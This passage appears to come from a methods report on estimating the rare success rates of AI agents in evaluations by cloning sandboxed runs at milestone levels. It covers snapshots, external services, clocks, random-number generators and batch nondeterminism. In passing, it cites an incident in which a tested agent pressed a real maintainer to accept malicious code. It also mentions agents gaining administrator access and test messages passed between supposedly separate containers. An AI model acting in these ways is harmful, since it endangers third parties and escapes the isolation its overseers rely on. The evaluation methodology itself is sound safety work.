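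Inspect also won't restore certain files, for security reasons. If the agent creates a setuid program (one that runs with its owner's permissions) in a saved directory, the run can't resume. Such programs could well appear in a test of whether an agent can gain administrator access. The failed restores would then be concentrated in runs that had made particular kinds of progress, and retrying wouldn't help because the same snapshot would fail every time.

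The evaluators' checks can also leave files behind. For example, importing a Python package usually writes compiled files to disk. DeltaBox can remove these traces by saving the sandbox before a test and restoring it afterwards. As with a restart message, the traces cause no bias if every run gets the same checks.

### Saving running processes

DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving terminal sessions, lists shell settings, background jobs and activated environments among the things a restart may need. An activated environment makes the shell use a particular set of installed packages. If the coding agent activated an environment and the clone starts with a new shell, importing one of its packages can fail even though every file is in place.

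Losing a process usually lowers V but can also raise it. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that had to start a virtual machine and make it reachable through a particular network port. An earlier copy of the program was still using the port, and the agent lost about three minutes repeatedly trying to stop it. A clone made from a disk copy would have started with the port free.

The files and processes in a snapshot must come from the same moment. A running program may have a file's earlier contents in memory, or hold the file open with a set position for its next write. If the evaluators restore a newer version of the file, the program will act on old information. DeltaBox therefore saves the files and processes between actions, when the agent's process is idle, and resumes a restored process only after its files are in place.

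Many coding agents, including Claude Code, can run inside the sandbox, in which case the harness is one of the processes to save. Crab doesn't save the harness process after every turn, because its memory changes almost every time. After a restore, the files may be newer than the harness's memory, and the harness may repeat commands whose effects are already on the disk.

Crab avoids this by replaying the old model responses to the harness, without repeating their actions, until the harness reaches the same point in the run as the files. To split a run this way, evaluators would have to check that the harness's context and counters also match the original run at that point.

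A full copy of a process also includes the state of any random-number generator in its memory, so clones may make the same "random" choices unless the evaluators reset it.

### Several machines

Some tasks need more than one machine. Suppose the coding agent's program runs on one machine and sends orders to a database on another. The evaluators save the program's machine, then save the database two seconds later. If the program sends an order between the two saves, the restored clone's database will contain that order, but the program's saved state will show it as unsent. The program will send it again, and the hidden test will fail because of the duplicate. If the evaluators had saved the database first, the program's state could show an order as sent that the saved database doesn't contain.

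*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that saving the parts of an environment separately can produce a copy of a state the environment was never in. The same can happen on one machine if a background program keeps writing to files while the evaluators copy them one by one.

The simplest remedy is to wait for the tool calls to finish, pause all the machines, save them, and then resume them. The snapshot must also account for messages still travelling between the machines. The evaluators can wait for these to arrive before pausing the machines, or save the messages too.

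Chandy and Lamport published a method in 1985 that doesn't require a pause. One machine saves its state and sends a marker to the others. Each of the others saves its state when it first receives a marker, then sends its own markers before any further messages. Each machine also records the messages that arrive on each connection between saving its state and receiving that connection's marker. This works if messages on each connection arrive in the order they were sent.

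The saved state is one the machines could have passed through, though they may never have been in it at any single moment. Such a state is enough to recover from a crash. For splitting, the evaluators would also have to check that it still meets the condition for the level, and that the method doesn't favour some states over others. Pausing the machines avoids these questions.

Each clone also needs its own copy of every machine, including the database, for the same reason that clones can't share a sandbox. The copies may also need separate networks, because the program will try to connect to the database at its old address.

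### Memory and processor limits

A clone can have the right files and processes but less memory than its parent, which can affect whether it succeeds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six setups for running Terminal-Bench 2.0, ranging from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processor limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with strict ones.

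The reason for the difference changed as the limits rose. Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether then raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because agents could use methods that needed more memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. With tight limits, the sandbox ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution.

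The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points over 227 problems. But these are averages, and a rare event could be much more sensitive to the memory limit. If a dangerous task can only be completed by running a large program, a tight limit could reduce p to zero.

The limits are therefore part of the state, and each clone needs the ones its parent had. If the initial runs had strict limits and the clones had none, the estimate would probably be too high. Even with the same limits, ten clones that start at once on one machine may each get less than their parent did, because they compete for the machine's processors and disks. Reserving a fixed share for each run, including the initial ones, would reduce this difference.

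A disk copy also doesn't reproduce how much memory is in use. If the coding agent left several programs running, its next installation might run out of memory. The same installation might work in a clone made from a disk copy, because the clone starts without those programs.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the sandbox, so that a brief spike doesn't end a run. Evaluators can retry a restore that failed before the agent did anything. But if a clone exceeds the limit after the agent has acted, they shouldn't keep restarting it from its snapshot until it survives, because that would keep only the continuations that use little memory. If the limit is part of the task, the clone has failed, but if it ran out of memory because the evaluators put too many sandboxes on one machine, they need to fix the crowding and rerun the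 whole batch.

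## Services outside the sandbox and the passage of time

Even a perfect copy of every machine in the sandbox leaves out external services, such as the package index, a website, a payment system or a company's shared database, because someone else runs them. These services keep changing while the snapshot is stored. The effect on the estimate depends on whether the run only reads from a service, also changes it, or shares it with other clones.

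### Services that a run only reads

The coding agent downloads packages from the index but never changes it. An uninterrupted run would send its next request soon after reaching the level, but a clone might send it a day later. In the meantime, V falls if someone removes the older version of the package and rises if someone publishes a new version without the conflict.

The clone also inherits what its parent read, and that information can go out of date. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday live-web tasks, rescored the same recorded runs of 77 tasks after controlled delays. Their scores fell as prices and availability changed, but fresh runs showed no systematic decline. A clone is somewhere between a recorded run and a fresh one, because it starts with old information and continues on the current web. For tasks like these, a delay probably lowers the estimate.

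Web tasks usually last for months before changes to the site break them completely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of web tasks from 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At a steady rate, that is about a quarter of a percent per week, so few tasks would break during a batch that lasts a few days.

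The content of the responses changes much more. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% had the same effect as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Results were identical for 90% of calls to developer tools, but for only 19–25% of calls to scholarly and government sources that rank search results. A package index probably resembles the developer tools, since published package versions rarely change.

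Tasks that run mostly in a sandbox can also drift. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repair. In 43% of those, at least one fault came from an external change, such as to a package version or a website.

Some services fluctuate rather than drift in one direction. If a website is slow on some days, a clone started on another day may find it faster or slower than the original run did. As with the package servers, this lowers the estimate when a fast day helps a run both before and after it reaches the level.

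When a website changes partway through a batch, evaluators who want to drop the affected clones need a rule that doesn't depend on how those clones performed. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the developers of one web agent excluded 55 benchmark tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Dropping clones because they failed on the changed site would raise the estimate in the same way.

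### Services that a run changes

Suppose the coding agent also has to upload its repaired program to an outside registry, and the evaluators take a snapshot just before the upload. If they stop the parent there and immediately start one clone, the registry is as the parent left it. When they start a second clone, the registry already contains the first clone's upload. If the registry refuses a second upload with the same version number, the second clone fails and the estimate is too low. If the second clone can download the first clone's finished program, the estimate is too high.

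Many services try to recognise repeated requests by giving each request an identifier and ignoring any request whose identifier they have already seen. This can fail when an agent repeats a step. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a system for restoring agents safely, an agent makes a bank transfer and then crashes. After the restore, the model repeats the transfer with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as new.

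Copying a machine's full memory can cause the opposite problem. Brooker, Graf and colleagues warn in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) that cloned virtual machines may generate the same identifiers. If ten clones sent uploads with the same identifier, the registry might carry out the first upload and treat the other nine as repeats.

Restoring a single-use access token can be a security fault but correct for splitting. *ACRFence* mentions a report of such tokens reappearing after someone restored a program for storing secrets, which an attacker could exploit. In splitting, however, if the parent had an unused token when it reached the level, every clone should have one too. When an outside service keeps the list of used tokens, only the first clone to try can use its copy.

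### Clones that compete for one resource

Suppose an outside build service has one free slot, and a run succeeds if it claims that slot. An ordinary run claims it with probability 0.2, so V is 0.2 at the level. The evaluators start ten clones, and a clone that claims the slot keeps it.

The first clone to try succeeds with probability 0.2. The second can succeed only if the first failed, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The third has probability 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128, and the tenth has only 0.027. These ten probabilities add up to the chance that at least one clone would claim the slot:

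1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893.

The expected share of successful clones is therefore 0.893/10 = 0.089, when it should be 0.2. This share depends on how many clones the evaluators start.

| Clones per parent | Expected share that succeed | Correct share divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 6.0 |

The table assumes a separate slot for each parent's clones. If all 930 clones in the first batch shared one slot, at most one could succeed, so the share of successful clones could not exceed 0.0011.

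Competition for the slot biases the estimate because it lowers the chances of every clone after the first, whereas shared random numbers add only variance. The formula for p_R − p doesn't cover this bias because it describes a single line of descent with no other clones.

Clones can also help each other. Suppose they run one after another, each has a 0.2 chance of solving the task alone, and the first to solve it leaves the solution where all the later ones find it. The k-th clone then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ. The average over ten clones is 0.64, more than three times the correct value of 0.2.

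Clones can affect one another even through services they only read. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, reports that websites checked for bots more often as the number of requests from one address rose. The researchers therefore ran one attempt at a time on each site and waited two minutes between attempts. The service that provides the model can have the same effect if it limits requests or slows down when hundreds of clones start together. Such interference usually lowers the estimate.

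Separate sandboxes don't always prevent contact between runs. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined an agent program that starts a separate container for each run but connects all of them to a default network. The researchers passed test messages between containers that had no shared folder.

### How Planarian reverses remote changes

Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built, can return some outside services to an earlier state along with the sandbox. It takes an ordinary snapshot of the local files and processes. For each change to a remote service, it records a compensating action, a later operation that reverses the change.

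The agent's requests go through a program called the state proxy. When the agent asks a database to change some rows, the proxy sends three statements as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. The first saves the rows that are about to change, the second makes the agent's change, and the third records which rows it affected. To reverse the change, the proxy writes back the old values and deletes any rows the agent added. If there were several changes, it reverses the latest one first.

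As with several machines, the local and remote parts must match. Otherwise, the sandbox might contain a report of a database update that has been undone in the database. Planarian pauses the sandbox between tool calls to save it. It also records the current position in the list of remote requests, so that a later rollback reverses only the requests after that position. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or write. Without that assumption, restoring old values could erase someone else's work or leave the agent with a mixture of old and new data.

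They measured how much time Planarian added by replaying recorded tool calls. It added 1% for nine system administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software build tasks, all of which changed only local state. It added 3% for 50 tasks in which an agent changed a PostgreSQL database through MCP, with a snapshot after every request. PostgreSQL was the only remote service they tested, and databases are among the easiest services to reverse. They did not measure whether an agent succeeds as often after a rollback as it would have without one.

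Evaluators who wanted to use Planarian for splitting would have to deal with three of its rules:

- It refuses requests that it can't reverse. As with SPROUT's ban on background processes, the estimate then applies only to an agent that always works under this rule.
- It doesn't let a forked sandbox use the proxy if the service offers only compensating actions. Some databases can create separate branches of their data, one for each clone. With other services, the evaluators would have to run the clones one at a time and roll back after each.
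- It tells the agent what it restored. The agent's context keeps its record of the abandoned attempt, and Planarian adds a description of the restored state and of how earlier attempts from that point turned out.

The last rule helps an agent recover from mistakes, but it would let the second clone learn from the first. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to saved points and read these descriptions scored 15 times as high as one without saved points. Part of that gain came from having more tries at the hard parts, so we can't tell how much the descriptions helped. Because the harness controls the context, evaluators could restore the parent's context without the descriptions.

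### Why an undone change still matters

Reversing a change does not put the service in the state it would have been in without the change. Suppose the coding agent adds an order to a PostgreSQL database, which numbers it 501. The proxy can delete the order, but PostgreSQL will normally number the next one 502. If the hidden test checks for order 501, the next clone will fail even if it completes the task correctly.

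Reversing a change leaves more behind when the service is connected to other systems or people. The service's log shows both the change and the reversal, and both may count towards a limit on requests. Any email the change triggered stays in the recipient's inbox. A clone that runs out of requests is less likely to succeed than its parent, but a useful reply to the email may help a clone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test on the live internet in July 2026 in which an agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and restoring a snapshot cannot undo the maintainer's response.

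Few agent systems attempt any reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recent recovery systems and concludes that all of them depend on how the service provider handles effects that have already left the sandbox.

Compensation is good enough for splitting if nothing it leaves behind affects the rest of the run. This condition plausibly holds for a private test database that sends no notifications, provided the test doesn't depend on details such as order numbers. It is much less likely to hold for a public website, where evaluators can't see what the site recorded or who noticed the activity.

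### Time limits, logins and clocks

Elapsed time is part of the state if anything later in the run depends on it, most directly when the run has a time limit. In the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time, and for some harnesses about 68% had. As with the count of tool calls, the harness should save the time used so far and continue from there. If the clock kept running while a snapshot was in storage, the clone could fail immediately.

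Logins are harder to save because an outside service controls when they expire. Suppose a login lasts an hour and the parent reaches the level after 50 minutes. A clone that starts the next day has an expired login, which usually lowers V. If the clone gets a new login, it has 60 minutes instead of the parent's remaining 10, which may raise V.

Open network connections cause a similar problem. As Brooker and colleagues explain, the common protocols TCP and TLS rely on the program at each end being unique. Ten clones can't all continue the same connection. Many programs reconnect automatically, which only causes a delay, but a program that waits forever for a reply could make the clone fail.

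Evaluators also have to decide what the clone's clock should show. If it shows the real time, it may jump by a day between two commands. Scheduled jobs may then all start at once, and programs waiting for a reply may time out. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that an agent may base a decision on the "current timestamp" without writing down the time itself, so after a restore the same words refer to a later time. For example, if the coding agent planned to inspect every file changed in the last hour and was then stored for a day, its search would find nothing.

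The agent may also change its plans when it notices the gap in time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), a study of agents that resume a conversation after a break, describes a case where two model setups responded differently to the same clock reading, so the direction of the error may depend on the model.

Setting the clock back to the time of the snapshot avoids the jump, but leaves the clone's clock behind the real time. Some services reject requests with old timestamps, and a website's newly issued security certificate may appear not to be valid yet. Setting the clock back is better when the run uses no outside services, but keeping the delay short and the clock correct is safer when it does.

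With fixed levels, evaluators can keep the delay short by starting the clones as soon as their parent reaches the level, without waiting for the other initial runs. Adaptive splitting makes this harder because it chooses the starting points only later.

Taking a snapshot takes time, which can matter in tasks that run in real time. In the game tests, pauses for snapshots can shift the timing of frames and so change the outcome, so Guo and colleagues included a version of the agent that took snapshots but never returned to them. It scored higher than the version without snapshots.

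### Replacing the live service

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by changing how the agent reaches the service. They must make the change from the start of every run, or the estimate would mix two different tasks.

| Substitute | How the task changes | Likely error if the result is taken as the live success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated service in the snapshot | Different content, users and security checks | Either direction |
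| Recorded responses | New requests fail | Too low |
| Fresh accounts | No account history, perhaps stricter limits | Usually too low |
| Clones one after another | Little, if the service resets completely | Depends on what remains and how long the clones wait |

A simulated service runs inside the sandbox, so the snapshot includes it and every clone gets its own copy. For the coding agent, the evaluators could copy the package index as it stood on one day. Splitting could then be unbiased for the task with that index, which is very close to the original task. Buchanan and colleagues made similar repairs to Terminal-Bench tasks that had drifted, removing the outside dependency where they could and otherwise fixing it at one version.

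Large websites are much harder to simulate. Xue and colleagues note that test environments contain few websites because full replicas of modern ones are so difficult to build. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) explains that a saved page doesn't reproduce the site's logins, timers or exchanges with its server, so saving the pages isn't enough. If the task involves other people, the evaluators might have a language model play them. That model's context is then part of the state, so the snapshot must include it.

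Recorded responses require fewer resources, but they cover only requests that someone has already made. Kamiński and colleagues used them to give every model the same conditions. In their system, a request close enough to a recorded one receives the recorded response, and any other request returns an error. A route the original run never took therefore fails, even if it would have worked on the live server. This is one reason they advise treating their success rates as lower bounds.

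For a rare event, the estimate could be far too low. If nine in ten successful runs depend on a request that isn't in the recording, the estimate would be a tenth of the live success rate, although it could still be right for the task with recorded responses. A developer who needs an upper bound for the live task couldn't use this estimate.

Recordings can also misrepresent the routes they cover. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) compared ways of archiving web pages and found that replaying recorded responses changed the pages' calls to browser functions by 13% on average, partly because the pages exchange data with live servers. Some responses must also be replayed in order. If a server returns "pending" for a job and later "finished", the snapshot must record how far the replay has got, or the clone will start again at "pending".

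Giving each clone a new account on the live service keeps its data separate. The evaluators then have to recreate everything the parent did in its account, and the new records may have different names or numbers from those in the clone's context. A new account may also face stricter limits than an old one. If the service counts requests by network address, as the websites in *Back to Basics* did, clones that share an address still share a request count, even with separate accounts.

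Running clones one after another stops them from using the service at the same time, but later clones can still find what earlier ones left. In the build service example, the expected share of successes is still 0.089 if the first clone to claim the slot keeps it. It returns to 0.2 only if the evaluators free the slot after each clone and nothing else has changed. If each clone takes an hour, the tenth starts nine hours after the first, by which time the login may have expired and the website may have changed.

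## Randomness in the model, the sandbox and the copies

Clones of one parent are supposed to differ only by chance. Each clone has to inherit the results of chance events that happened before the parent reached the level, but later chance events can differ between clones.

Suppose a script generates a random password for a test database when the sandbox starts, and the coding agent copies the password into the program's settings. If the restart generates a new password for the database, the settings and the agent's context still contain the old one, and the clone can't log in. The restart could change the password everywhere, which is harmless if nothing depends on its specific characters, but keeping the old one is easier.

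A value can also be set early in a run but have no effect until after the run is cloned. For example, the script might choose the hidden test's inputs at the start and store them where the agent can't see them. Runs that reach the level then have the same mix of inputs as new runs, so the evaluators can draw new inputs for each clone. They couldn't do this with the package server, because it affected which runs reached the level. They also couldn't do it if the visible tests used the same inputs, because passing those tests would be evidence about them.

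### Copied and reseeded generators

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The generator's current state determines every number that follows. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) apply this to agents in *The Token Not Taken*. The model's next response is a draw from a distribution if the generator's state is not fixed, but it is fully determined when that state is fixed along with the weights, the context, the sampling procedure and the numerical details of the computation.

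If ten clones start with the same generator state, they draw the same numbers and, if nothing else differs, do the same things. The average is still correct, as the proof for one level showed. Giving each clone a new seed of its own also keeps the average correct, because a good generator's future numbers are, for practical purposes, unrelated to those that brought the run to the level.

Reseeding biases the estimate if the restart returns the generator to the run's original seed. Suppose a run reaches the level if its first random number is below 0.1 and then succeeds if its second is also below 0.1, so the true success probability is p = 0.01. A clone restarted from the original seed draws its parent's first number again and uses it as the second. That number was below 0.1, so every clone succeeds, and the estimate averages 0.1.

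Evaluators could also mistakenly give every clone in every batch the same seed, such as 42. The clones would then all succeed or all fail, and repeating the batch would give the same result. Each clone needs its own new seed.

### What similar clones are worth

Let v be the variance of one clone's result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and let r be the correlation between the results of two clones of the same parent. The variance of the total over m clones is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, or mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the fraction that succeed:

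(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The first factor is the variance for independent clones, and the second is the multiple by which the correlation increases it. So m clones provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty clones with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent clones.

| Correlation r | Worth of 5 clones | Worth of 20 clones | Worth of 100 clones |
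|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worth can never exceed 1/r, however many clones the evaluators start. If r is high, they learn more by starting more initial runs.

Clones are correlated even when each has its own random numbers, because they share their parent's state. In that case r is the variance of V between parents, divided by V̄(1 − V̄), where V̄ is the average of V. In the example with clean and flawed installations, one parent in twenty has V = 0.2 and the others have V = 0. V̄ is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0019, so r = 0.0019/0.0099, or about 0.19. Ten clones then give as much information as about 3.7 independent runs. If the clones also share a generator state and nothing else varies, r is 1 and all ten give only as much information as one run.

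Suppose 100 runs reach the level in this example and the evaluators start ten clones from each. The table compares the result they would expect from 1,000 unrelated attempts with the results when the clones have separate random numbers and when the clones are identical.

| Clones | Typical error, as a share of the true fraction | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as 1,000 unrelated attempts | 31% | 0.004% |
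| Same parent, separate random numbers | 52% | 1% |
| Identical | 99% | 37% |

A confidence interval computed as if the clones were unrelated is therefore too narrow. The problem is worst when no clone succeeds. After n unrelated attempts without a success, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 0.003 for 1,000 attempts. But 1,000 identical clones of 100 parents provide only as much information as 100 unrelated attempts, for which the limit is 0.03. The true rate is 0.01, so the 0.003 limit would be wrong whenever a batch had no successes, which happens in 37% of batches.

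With fixed levels, the evaluators can avoid this by counting all the descendants of one initial run as a single result and calculating the interval from the differences between initial runs. With adaptive levels, the descendants of different initial runs affect one another, so the evaluators have to repeat the whole procedure. Either method can still fail if the successes come from a rare type of parent. Most batches will not include one and will give an estimate that is too low, while a few will give one that is far too high. This can produce the apparent bias that Bréhier and colleagues discuss, even when the restarts are faithful.

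Evaluators can also make clones less alike on purpose. If the next step of the task uses one of two test files with equal probability, they can randomly assign each file to five of the ten clones. Each clone still has an even chance of getting either file, so the estimate stays unbiased if the levels are fixed, and it usually varies less.

### Generators inside a restored machine

Brooker and colleagues explain that reseeding the operating system's random number generator after restoring a virtual machine isn't enough, because many programs run their own generators. These programs take a seed from the operating system only at startup or occasionally, and calculate later numbers from it.

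The coding agent's clones will usually diverge anyway, since the server samples the model's tokens outside the sandbox. But if a test program that was already running at the time of cloning picks random inputs, all ten clones may get the same inputs, which would raise r.

Brooker and colleagues compare three ways for programs to find out that someone has cloned their machine:

- MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, a proposed Linux setting, erases marked parts of memory when the machine is suspended. A generator that finds its state erased gets a new seed.
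- VmGenId, which Microsoft introduced in 2012, is a random identifier that changes when someone restores or clones the machine.
- SysGenId, also a proposal for Linux, is a counter that programs can watch. It can also report whether every program watching it has responded, so a harness could wait for this before sending the next command.

Linux has supported VmGenId since version 5.18, released in 2022, and uses it to reseed the operating system's random number generator. Programs with their own random number generators still have to respond to a change in VmGenId themselves. Evaluators can check a setup by starting two clones and comparing the random numbers each long-running program produces.

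None of these mechanisms changes a number that a program generated before the snapshot and uses afterwards. Brooker and colleagues treat this as a security problem, because two machines could use the same encryption key. But in splitting, the clone should keep that number, just as it should keep the database password. Erasing secrets from memory can make a restart unfaithful if the program can't get them back.

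Duplicated random numbers cause bias when they make clones interfere with each other. For example, an outside registry may reject duplicate identifiers. Another example, from Brooker and colleagues, is the random delay that programs add before retrying a failed request. Clones with the same delays retry at the same moment and can overload a service that could have handled their requests one at a time.

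Timing is another source of chance in the sandbox, for example when two background programs race to write a file. Restoring a snapshot can change the odds of which program writes first. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (Ustiugov, Petrov et al., 2021) found that short programs took 95% longer on average when they started from a snapshot than when they were already in memory, because the machine loaded its memory from disk piece by piece as the program needed it. In an hour-long run, this delay mainly affects the first moments after the restart, but a command with a tight time limit could fail. Loading the needed memory before the clone resumes removes most of the delay.

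### Why models vary at temperature zero

Temperature is the setting that controls how often the model's server chooses less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the server always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same context should always produce the same response. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

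The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which individual users can't see or control. When the software kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

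Differences this small matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed texts singly and in batches of 32. The model's top choice differed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. When they repeated the single runs, nothing changed. But a response has many steps, and one different token changes the context for all the later ones. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of responses differed between single and batched processing.

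Most agents run above temperature zero, where batching slightly changes token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that this may affect performance too. In one common number format, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a typical change of 0.084 in the gap between the top two token scores. At temperature one, a change of that size moves two equally likely tokens from 50% each to about 52% and 48%. Ordinary sampling adds far more variation, and the changes from batching probably favour different actions at different steps, so the effect on V is likely to be small.

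### When the server changes between the run and its clones

This variation does not bias splitting if clones run under the same mix of server conditions that their parents would have. The success probability V is then an average over both batch sizes and sampled tokens, and each clone has the correct V.

The estimate is biased when the clones run under a different mix of batch sizes than ordinary runs do. Suppose the coding agent runs at temperature zero and, just after the level, two possible repairs have almost equal scores. In a small batch the model picks the repair that passes the hidden test, and in a large batch it picks the other. If one request in ten ordinarily lands in a small batch, V is 0.1. Clones that all start at night, when every batch is small, would all succeed, and the estimate would be ten times too high. If the evaluators started hundreds of clones at once and made every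 batch large, none would succeed.

Differences in hardware can have larger effects. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the number and type of graphics processors, the batch size and the numerical precision changed the accuracy of reasoning models, even when the models always chose the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal add that a provider may route requests differently, and that a user's seed usually can't control any of this. If a provider keeps each run on one type of machine but assigns the run's clones to machines afresh, the restart redraws a hidden variable, as it did with the package server.

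Restarting a run can change the rounding. An uninterrupted run usually adds to the server's stored results token by token, but a clone on another server has to recompute them for its whole context, perhaps in one pass. Thinking Machines Lab explains that some software adds numbers in a different order in these two cases. The clone's first few probabilities may then differ slightly from its parent's, although ordinary runs also sometimes lose their stored results and have to recompute them.

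Evaluators who use a provider's model can mix initial runs and clones throughout the day and keep the number of simultaneous requests steady. If they run the model themselves, they can use slower software whose results don't depend on batching. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the lab's improved version of this consistent software. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes keeping the fast calculation and checking its tokens against a consistent one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed choices in 32,640 steps at a higher numerical precision, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

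At temperature zero, removing this variation creates a new difficulty. If the sandbox is deterministic too, every clone repeats its parent exactly.

### Perturbing a deterministic system

Suppose 1,000 runs begin with differently worded instructions, everything after that is deterministic, and one run succeeds. If the evaluators make ten clones of every run that reaches the level, the ten clones of the successful run succeed and all other clones fail, so the estimate is 10/(1,000 × 10) = 0.001. Counting the successes among the original runs would give the same estimate without making any clones. If the instructions were also identical, all the runs would succeed or all would fail, and there would be no small probability to estimate.

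Climate researchers face this problem because many of their models are deterministic. Their usual solution is to change each clone very slightly and rely on chaos, the tendency of small differences in such a system to grow. Wouters and Bouchet (2015), in *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis*, tested this on Lorenz '96, a simple model of the atmosphere, by estimating the chance that its energy passes a high threshold. They judged the error from the added noise in three ways:

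- They ran 10,000 simulations with the same noise at the same times but without copying or discarding any. Below a certain noise strength, the chance of passing a high threshold did not change noticeably.
- They halved the noise in the full method and checked that the estimates stayed the same.
- They compared the estimates with a long series of ordinary simulations.

The first check simulates the interrupted process, whose success rate is p_R, 10,000 times, so it measures the bias p_R − p directly. This works only for events common enough to appear in ordinary simulations. At one threshold, the copying method's typical error was about 5%, compared with 50% for the same number of ordinary simulations.

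Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, used slightly perturbed copies in a much larger model. For European heat waves that recur every 10 to 300 years, their results agreed with an ordinary 1,000-year simulation. They also estimated return times of millions of years, which that simulation is too short to check.

Small perturbations don't help if the event ends before the clones diverge. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, found this with sudden peaks in a version of Lorenz '96. Clones perturbed as they crossed a level reached almost the same peak as their parents. Finkel and O'Gorman therefore started the clones earlier and rejected any that failed to cross the level, which made sampling about ten times as efficient as ordinary simulation. They also added weak noise throughout every simulation, not just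 to the clones. Splitting is then unbiased for the noisy model, which may differ from the original, but below a certain noise strength the distribution they were studying barely changed.

*Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) applied early splitting to hot days and heavy daily rainfall in an idealised climate model. *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations* (Finkel, 2026) derives how early to split for each of two very simple chaotic systems. The best lead time is the time the perturbation takes to grow to the size of the target event. If differences double at every step and the perturbation starts at a thousandth of that size, this takes about ten steps.

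For an agent at temperature zero, evaluators could raise the temperature slightly from the start of every run. They could then lower it in stages and check whether the chance of reaching an early level changes, much as Wouters and Bouchet halved their noise. A small edit to the prompt, such as an extra space, is harder to check this way because it can't be reduced in stages. Even with temperature, a stable chance of reaching an early level doesn't guarantee that the chance of a rare success is equally stable.

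Clones can also have too little time to diverge. If the coding agent has already written its final repair when it passes the visible tests, all ten clones will probably submit the same program, and r will be close to 1 even at an ordinary temperature. Cloning at an earlier level, before the agent has settled on a repair, lets the clones try different ones.

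## Starting from prepared milestone states

To clone a run at a level, evaluators need a run that has reached it. They can avoid this by building a prepared state, a starting point that no agent reached. For the coding agent, an engineer could install the package in a fresh sandbox, write a message telling the agent that the import works, and start every second-stage run from there. The evaluators build one prepared state for each later stretch of the task, measure the pass rate from each, and multiply the rates together.

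### One state in place of many

In the proof for one level, the true probability was p = q × E[V(S)], where E[V(S)] is the average of V over the states that runs reach. If the restart kernel instead ignores the state a run reached and always produces a prepared state s*, the estimate has mean q × V(s*). It is then unbiased only if V(s*) happens to equal E[V(S)].

In the earlier example, one working import in twenty came from a clean installation, with V = 0.2. The others had V = 0, so the average was 0.01. None of these states has V = 0.01, so no single prepared state gives the right estimate. An engineer who installs the package carefully would probably produce a clean installation, and the estimate would then be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is twenty times the true value. An engineer who copied the most common installation to be realistic would build a flawed one, and the estimate would be zero.

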